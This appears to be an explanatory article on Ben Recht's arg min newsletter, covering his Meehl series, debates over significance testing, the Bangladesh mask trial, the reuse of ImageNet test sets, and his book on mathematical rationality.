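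The Meehl series took three months. By 22 May 2024 Recht had published 13 posts and was five lectures into a course of twelve.

Meehl's best-known argument is about significance tests, which measure how surprising the data would be if there were no effect. Psychologists' theories often predict only a direction, for example that anxious children do worse at school. The researcher then tests whether the data rule out a difference of exactly zero. But in psychology nearly everything is at least slightly correlated with everything else, because the same things (family, health, money) affect so much of people's lives. Meehl called this the crud factor. Because of it, the difference is almost never exactly zero, whatever the theory. A large enough study will detect that difference, and a theory with no merit still has about an even chance of predicting its direction.

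Suppose every pair of traits has a true correlation of 0.1, in one direction or the other, and a worthless theory predicts the direction no better than a coin toss. With 100 people in the study, the theory passes the usual one-sided test about 13% of the time, not the 5% people often assume. With 1,000 people it passes about 47% of the time, and with 10,000 it passes half the time. So collecting more data makes a worthless theory more likely to pass. Meehl contrasted this with physics, where a theory often predicts a particular number and better measurements make the test harder to pass.

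The crud factor is one of ten "obfuscating factors" that Meehl went through in lectures 6 to 8, which a podcast on the course covered in *Episode 35*. Some of the others work in the opposite direction. For example, a study with too few people can make a good theory fail. Journals that prefer positive results then leave many of the failures unpublished. Counting passes and failures in published papers is therefore a poor way to judge a theory.

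The argument applies readily to computing, where the samples are much bigger. A company that shows two versions of a web page to ten million people can detect a difference far too small to matter. Kun, a mathematician and programmer, recommended the finished series in *Ben Recht on Meehl's Philosophical Psychology* and noted that Recht simplified Meehl's ideas and added examples and commentary with today's computerized world in mind. A year later, Recht made a related complaint that academics in his own field, machine learning, put too much emphasis on statistical gatekeeping and too little on open data and models. He also argued that the way academics create expertise badly distorts any attempt to pool significance results across studies.

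Kun wrote that the series "loosely tracks" the lectures, which seems to have helped. Recht had no class to prepare for on Monday, and anyone who wanted the full version could watch the videos. He enjoyed the exercise enough to recommend it to others, and in July 2025 he said he needed to find another professor's class to blog the following summer.

In the blog post *TLDR of Argmin's Summary of Half of the Meehl Lectures* (2024), a programmer called Recht's version "a much better read" than the videos but joked that no busy scientist had time for 13 posts on less than half the course. The programmer therefore wrote a shorter summary, which came down to "it's all Bayes and incentives", where "Bayes" means updating your beliefs as evidence comes in. Recht might not have agreed about Bayes. In his March 2026 post on optimal control, he made fun of people who think that good decisions need only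 the right cost function and "proper Bayesian updating".

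## What does the newsletter argue, and how have readers answered?

Recht complained about significance tests well before he blogged about Meehl's lectures. His main example on the old site was a huge trial of face masks in Bangladesh, which much of the media in 2021 took as confirmation that masks work. The researchers paired 600 villages and randomly picked one of each pair to get free masks, information and reminders for eight weeks. They reported that 0.76% of people in the comparison villages had Covid symptoms and then tested positive for antibodies, against 0.69% in the mask villages.

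Recht (2021), in *Effect size is significantly more important than statistical significance*, objected that the researchers gave these percentages without the number of cases. He showed why that matters with two imaginary pairs of villages, each pair made up of a mask village and a comparison village. In the first pair, where each village has 10,000 people, the mask village has 136 cases and the comparison village has 75. In the second, where each has 6,000 people, the mask village has no cases and the comparison village has 46. The mask villages have about 12% more cases in total, but the average of their two case rates is about 10% lower.

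The researchers then released their data, and Recht counted 1,106 cases in the comparison villages and 1,086 in the mask villages. In *Mask RCT revisited* (2021) he refused to compute a p-value, because he thought a reduction of about 10% was too small to be useful even if it was real. Six days later he computed one anyway, in *The cult of statistical significance and the Bangladesh Mask RCT* (2021). Treating all 342,000 people as independent gives p = 0.009, which looks convincing. But people in the same village infect one another, so each extra villager adds less information than a stranger from elsewhere would. The usual correction divides the sample size by

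$$DE = 1 + (m-1)\rho ,$$

where m is the average number of people per village (about 570) and ρ measures how alike people in a village are. Recht estimated ρ at 0.007. That makes DE about 5, leaves an effective sample of just under 70,000, and raises the p-value to 0.14.

Jason Abaluck, one of the trial's leaders, accused Recht of "reverse p-hacking". P-hacking means trying different analyses until one comes out significant, and Abaluck thought Recht had picked one that would hide the effect. He explained in *Jason Abaluck writes me about masks and the Bangladesh RCT study* (Abaluck, 2021) that the mask group was larger, so the raw difference of 20 cases understated the benefit, which he put at 105 cases after allowing for group size. Because the campaign raised mask-wearing only from 12% to 41%, he thought universal masking might cut cases by a third.

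Abaluck was right about the 20 cases. Recht's p-value of 0.14 is also less reliable than it looks, because his correction ignores the pairing of villages, which usually makes a trial more precise. By his formula, the result would be significant again if ρ were below about 0.002. But both men accepted the 10% figure, and a p-value can't show whether a 10% reduction justifies a national policy.

*Review 19*, a reader's notes on another of Recht's old posts, highlights the general problem that a significance test measures the size of an effect relative to its uncertainty. For example, a treatment that helps by 1 point, with a standard error of 0.4, passes the usual test, while one that helps by 5 points, with a standard error of 3, fails it, although you might well prefer the second.

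Another reader, b_b, who runs pharmacology at a small drug company, wrote on the discussion site Hubski that Recht "should stay in his lane". b_b pointed out that researchers who plan a trial properly first decide what size of effect would matter, then recruit enough people to have a good chance of detecting it. A statistically significant result should then also be a useful one. Recht's figures partly support this, as he calculated that a trial would need 1.1 million people to detect a 10% reduction reliably. The argument is weaker where data are easy to collect and nobody has to choose a sample size.

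### What are tests for?

On 9 October 2024 the philosopher Deborah Mayo gave a talk at Berkeley defending significance tests, and Recht was on the panel. He then wrote a post, "What is Statistics' Purpose?", and she answered on her blog with *Response to Ben Recht's post ("What is Statistics' Purpose?")* (2024). He replied with "A Use Theory of Testing", and she responded in her comments section. By January 2025 he had written up his side as a paper, *A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics* (2025), in which he thanks her for helpful conversations.

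Recht starts from the management theorist Stafford Beer's slogan that "the purpose of a system is what it does". He thinks that after a century of effort, significance tests still don't reliably tell scientists what is true. But in practice, regulators, software companies and journals use them to decide which drugs to allow on the market, which features to release and which papers to publish. So he concludes that "the purpose of statistical tests is regulation".

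He calls a rule of this kind "ex ante policy", because everyone agrees on it before seeing the data. For a randomized trial with n people, the rule could be to approve the treatment if

$$R \ge \frac{t}{\sqrt{n}} ,$$

where R is the correlation between getting the treatment and doing well. With t = 1.96 this is the ordinary 5% significance test. In a trial of 600 people, R would have to be at least 0.08. Recht doesn't mind much whether t is 1.96 or 2, since a community has to pick some number. The rule is open and hard to argue with afterwards, and people who want a stricter one can campaign for it. Working out what the data say about a theory is a separate job. He calls that "ex post inference" and thinks it depends on judgement, with no formula to do it for you.

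Mayo agrees that tests regulate but says they also provide evidence. Her central idea is severity, meaning that a claim passes a severe test only if it would probably have failed were it false. A significant result therefore supports only the modest claim that the effect isn't due to chance, not the researcher's favourite explanation of it. Meehl complained that psychologists inferred the explanation from the result, and Mayo says statisticians have long called that inference a fallacy.

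Severity also applies to claims about the size of an effect. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 2 points more than a placebo, with a standard error of 1. The severity of the claim "the true effect is more than c" is the probability of getting a result smaller than 2 points if the true effect were only c. It is 98% for "more than zero", 84% for "more than 1 point", and 16% for "more than 3 points". This addresses much of Recht's 2021 complaint, because a huge trial that finds a trivial effect gives high severity only to claims about trivial effects.

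She sorted the criticisms of tests into two groups. Some critics point to misuse, such as reading a p-value as the probability that a theory is true. Others assume a different idea of evidence, usually a Bayesian one, in which the method's error rate doesn't matter once you have the data. In her view, the hundred years of fighting have been about this second criticism, and nobody doubts that tests can control error rates. She added that people who say science has a replication crisis rely on tests themselves, because a failed replication is usually a non-significant result.

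Recht answered that tests don't stop two scientists from completely disagreeing about the same data. He said nobody he had met thinks the trials run by software companies severely test anything, though they are useful for quality control. Mayo saw no reason such a trial couldn't be a severe test, if it would probably have come out differently had the claim been false. Recht had annoyed physicists by arguing against using p-values in the discovery of the Higgs boson. Mayo replied that tests had been valuable there for negative results, when a promising bump in the data faded as more came in.

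Recht quotes Mayo's statement that tests "constrain the human tendency to selectively favor views they believe in" and says he would change it only slightly. They disagree about whether to judge a tool by its properties or by what people do with it. Mayo blames the users for a century of misuse, but if you accept Beer's slogan, that misuse counts against the test itself.

Mayo has the stronger argument on regulation. The US drug regulator usually asks for two significant trials. A useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit in each trial, so it would pass both about once in 1,600 attempts. That low rate makes the rule worth having, and it also means that passing both trials is some evidence about the drug. Recht's argument is stronger for journals, where researchers can run many tests and publish the ones that worked, so the stated error rate no longer applies.

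Statisticians have had a similar argument. A 2019 editorial in an American Statistical Association journal recommended dropping the phrase "statistically significant". A task force set up by the association's president replied in 2021 that properly used tests are important tools that "should not be abandoned". *Comments on "The ASA p-value statement 10 years on"* (2026), on Mayo's blog, quotes the task force's statement.

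### The test Recht trusts

Recht is much less suspicious of the holdout test, in which you set some data aside while building a prediction method, then count the method's errors on that data. Textbooks warn you to use the held-out data only once, because with repeated use you will end up choosing whichever method happens to suit those examples. Machine learning researchers have ignored this warning for decades and compete on the same public test sets. In a 2023 post, which *train test split* (2025) summarizes, Recht argued that reusing test sets this way works surprisingly well for comparing models.

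His evidence came from "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?", a paper he published in 2019 with Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had by then used as a test for most of a decade. Recht and his colleagues made a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran years of published models on it. If the field had been fitting its methods to the old photographs, recent models should have lost their advantage. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and gains on the old test came with even larger gains on the new one. The group attributed the fall to slightly harder photographs rather than to reuse of the old ones.

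In theory, reusing a test set can be disastrous. In 2015, Moritz Hardt described a trick he called "wacky boosting". Suppose a contest has 1,000 public yes-or-no questions and shows entrants their score after each entry. An entrant can submit 2,000 sheets of random answers, keep the roughly 1,000 that score above half, and answer each question by majority vote among those. This gets about 79% of the public questions right, but only half of any new ones.

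Recht says this doesn't seem to happen in practice and that he has "no idea why". He repeated the point at a conference in March 2025, where Mayo was again speaking, after the philosopher Ben Jantzen suggested that public leaderboards (rankings of contestants by score) invite something like p-hacking. In *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*, Mayo (2025) wondered whether the theory doesn't describe real contests or whether contestants don't bother to cheat. She also noticed that one of Recht's own papers, which he had cited in support, often found significant differences between public and hidden scores, but she allowed that the differences might be small. If so, Recht's 2021 advice to look at the effect size first would apply here.

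Even so, the new ImageNet photographs show how limited the holdout test is. The models made many more mistakes on them, although the researchers had tried to change nothing. You can use holdout scores to judge which model is likely to be better on similar data, but not how often it will be wrong once the data change. The drop also depends on the model. In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures on the web, lost about 6 points on the new photographs, while an older network with the same score on the original test lost about 12. So the 2019 figures describe the image classifiers of the 2010s and aren't a fixed limit on AI.

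In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) accept that a holdout score estimates a model's error on new data if the test examples are numerous, independent of the model, and drawn from the same source as the new data. But they argue that people usually want to draw broader conclusions, each of which needs its own evidence. A weather model with the best average score may not be the best choice for a government that has to decide when to issue warnings. In a contest to predict how young people's lives would turn out, every model did badly. That could mean lives are unpredictable, or just that the organizers had too little data or hadn't measured the right things. Recht's paper on ImageNet can't settle such questions because it only tests whether scores hold up on similar photographs.

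In summer 2025, Recht complained about statistical gatekeeping at NeurIPS, which has authors fill in a checklist that covers error bars. In *Standard error of what now* (2025), he objected that the conference didn't also require code, and blamed this on its dependence on private companies. In *Metascience of pull requests* (2025), he said openness was the only norm he would push for.

Some statisticians disliked his dismissal of their subject. Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models*, recommended an article by the statistician Weijie Su on why language models need statistical methods, and noted that the models' output is inherently random. Her co-blogger Andrew Gelman looked for a compromise in *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes* (2025). He suspected that the dispute was partly about wording, since Su asks in his title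 whether language models "need" statistical foundations but says in his abstract that they would "benefit" from statistics. Gelman and Recht already had similar views on rules for science. Gelman values preregistration (publishing your analysis plan in advance) but wouldn't make it compulsory, and Recht said he strongly agreed.

### Good on average

*The Quantification Trap* (2026) extends Recht's argument about bureaucracy from tests to numbers in general. It describes how a convenient summary turns into a goal. People in charge can't see everything, so those on the ground send them figures. Once everyone measures the same way, the figures look objective, and anyone who disagrees with them looks irrational. Eventually, raising the figures becomes a goal in itself. Recht admits that none of this is new and credits several books from before 2000, including James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State*.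 He wonders why we keep doing it, and thinks computers are a large part of the answer because they made measurement automatic and hard to notice. He also grants that large societies need shared numbers to act together.

Nine days later he turned to what the numbers leave out. Cochrane is an organization that publishes long reviews of medical evidence, and in *Individual Experience vs. The Cochrane Review* (2026) Recht asks what such evidence can tell a single patient. He imagines a trial of 600 people in which 20% of the untreated group and 10% of the treated group have a bad outcome. It is tempting to say that the drug halves your risk. But two very different drugs could produce this result:

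| Out of every 100 people | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by the drug | 10 | 20 |
| Harmed by the drug | 0 | 10 |
| Bad outcome either way | 10 | 0 |
| Fine either way | 80 | 70 |
| **Bad outcomes without the drug** | **20** | **20** |
| **Bad outcomes with the drug** | **10** | **10** |

Drug A never hurts anyone, while drug B causes every bad outcome in the treated group. The trial can't distinguish them, because each person either gets the drug or doesn't, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Recht says a trial can at least estimate the fraction of people who would benefit, but in this example that fraction could be anywhere from 10% to 20%.

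He goes too far in the other direction when he writes that he can infer "nothing" about his own outcome from the result alone. If all you know about yourself is that you resemble the people in the trial, your odds are better with either drug. You would want to know more before taking drug B, and a doctor who knows you could help. He is also wrong that you can't run randomized trials of physical therapy. Researchers have run thousands, although it is hard to hide from patients which treatment they are getting.

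Some readers called Recht's early June post his best, and others called it his worst. He replied in *The Objective Pursuit of Knowledge* (2026) that both were right. He added that trials often admit only certain kinds of patients and strictly control their treatment, which makes the average more reliable but less like anyone's real life. He also called evidence-based medicine postmodern, because it replaces the search for truth with a search for whatever improves a number. He expected the word to make some readers stop partway through the post.

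### The Irrational Decision

Recht published the quantification posts just after spending several weeks writing about his book, *The Irrational Decision* (Princeton University Press, 2026). The book is a history of what he calls mathematical rationality, the belief that making a good decision means calculating the best option. It mainly covers optimization, game theory, statistical prediction and the randomized trial. He argues that these methods work very well on some problems but also shape which problems we notice, since a computer can only automate a decision after someone has thrown away the parts that don't fit into data. Recht felt that the book implied the quantification trap throughout, though he never stated it there.

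The book has the same subject as his 2024 seminar with Dasgupta, "The Philosophy and History of Automated Decision Making". Students there discussed a draft of an essay that Recht later published on the blog. The posts on Meehl and on the purpose of statistics discuss some of the same topics. Recht had planned to end the book with a chapter on individual experience, but it grew too large. He now thinks it will have to be a separate book, and in May 2026 he said he would try to develop it in the newsletter first.

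*The Uses and Abuses of Statistics* (2025), an episode of the podcast Increments recorded before the book came out, was friendly to the book. The hosts thought Recht might be even more suspicious than they were of Bayesianism and predictions of AI doom. In late April 2026 he had four book events in about a week, including a seminar at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. People he talked to about the book often asked whether they should stop optimizing their own lives. He didn't tell them to stop, and admitted to obsessing over his coffee setup, exercise and writing schedule. According to a post listed on Reletter, he starts seeing things he should have added or changed within minutes of picking up a printed copy of the book.

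### Who reads arg min?

Reletter shows arg min's subscriber figure only to paying customers. Philosophers and statisticians, including Mayo, Gelman and Hullman, have argued with the newsletter. Cosma Shalizi, another statistician, was planning to turn a talk on generative AI into a blog post in March 2026 when Recht published one on the same ideas. In *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026), Shalizi wrote that Recht had "scooped" him generously, and sent readers to Recht's version.

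Doctors are another audience. Sensible Medicine, a newsletter about medical evidence, interviewed Recht for *Math Professor Ben Recht and I Discuss P-values and Confidence Intervals* (2024). It also ran his guest column, *Adam Cifu and Vinay Prasad are Both Wrong about A New Masking Trial*, in which he disagreed with two of its regular writers. Their posts on the trial had drawn nearly 100,000 readers, so the column may have reached people who had never seen arg min.

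*A statistic is as a statistic does* (2025), on a software engineering blog, links one of Recht's posts on human and statistical decisions to the idea that organizations gain control by ignoring information. *Commentary on Ben Recht*, a response to the Increments episode, praises him as a serious scholar who "thinks for himself". Damek's lesson on policy gradients is still the clearest example of someone teaching from the blog.
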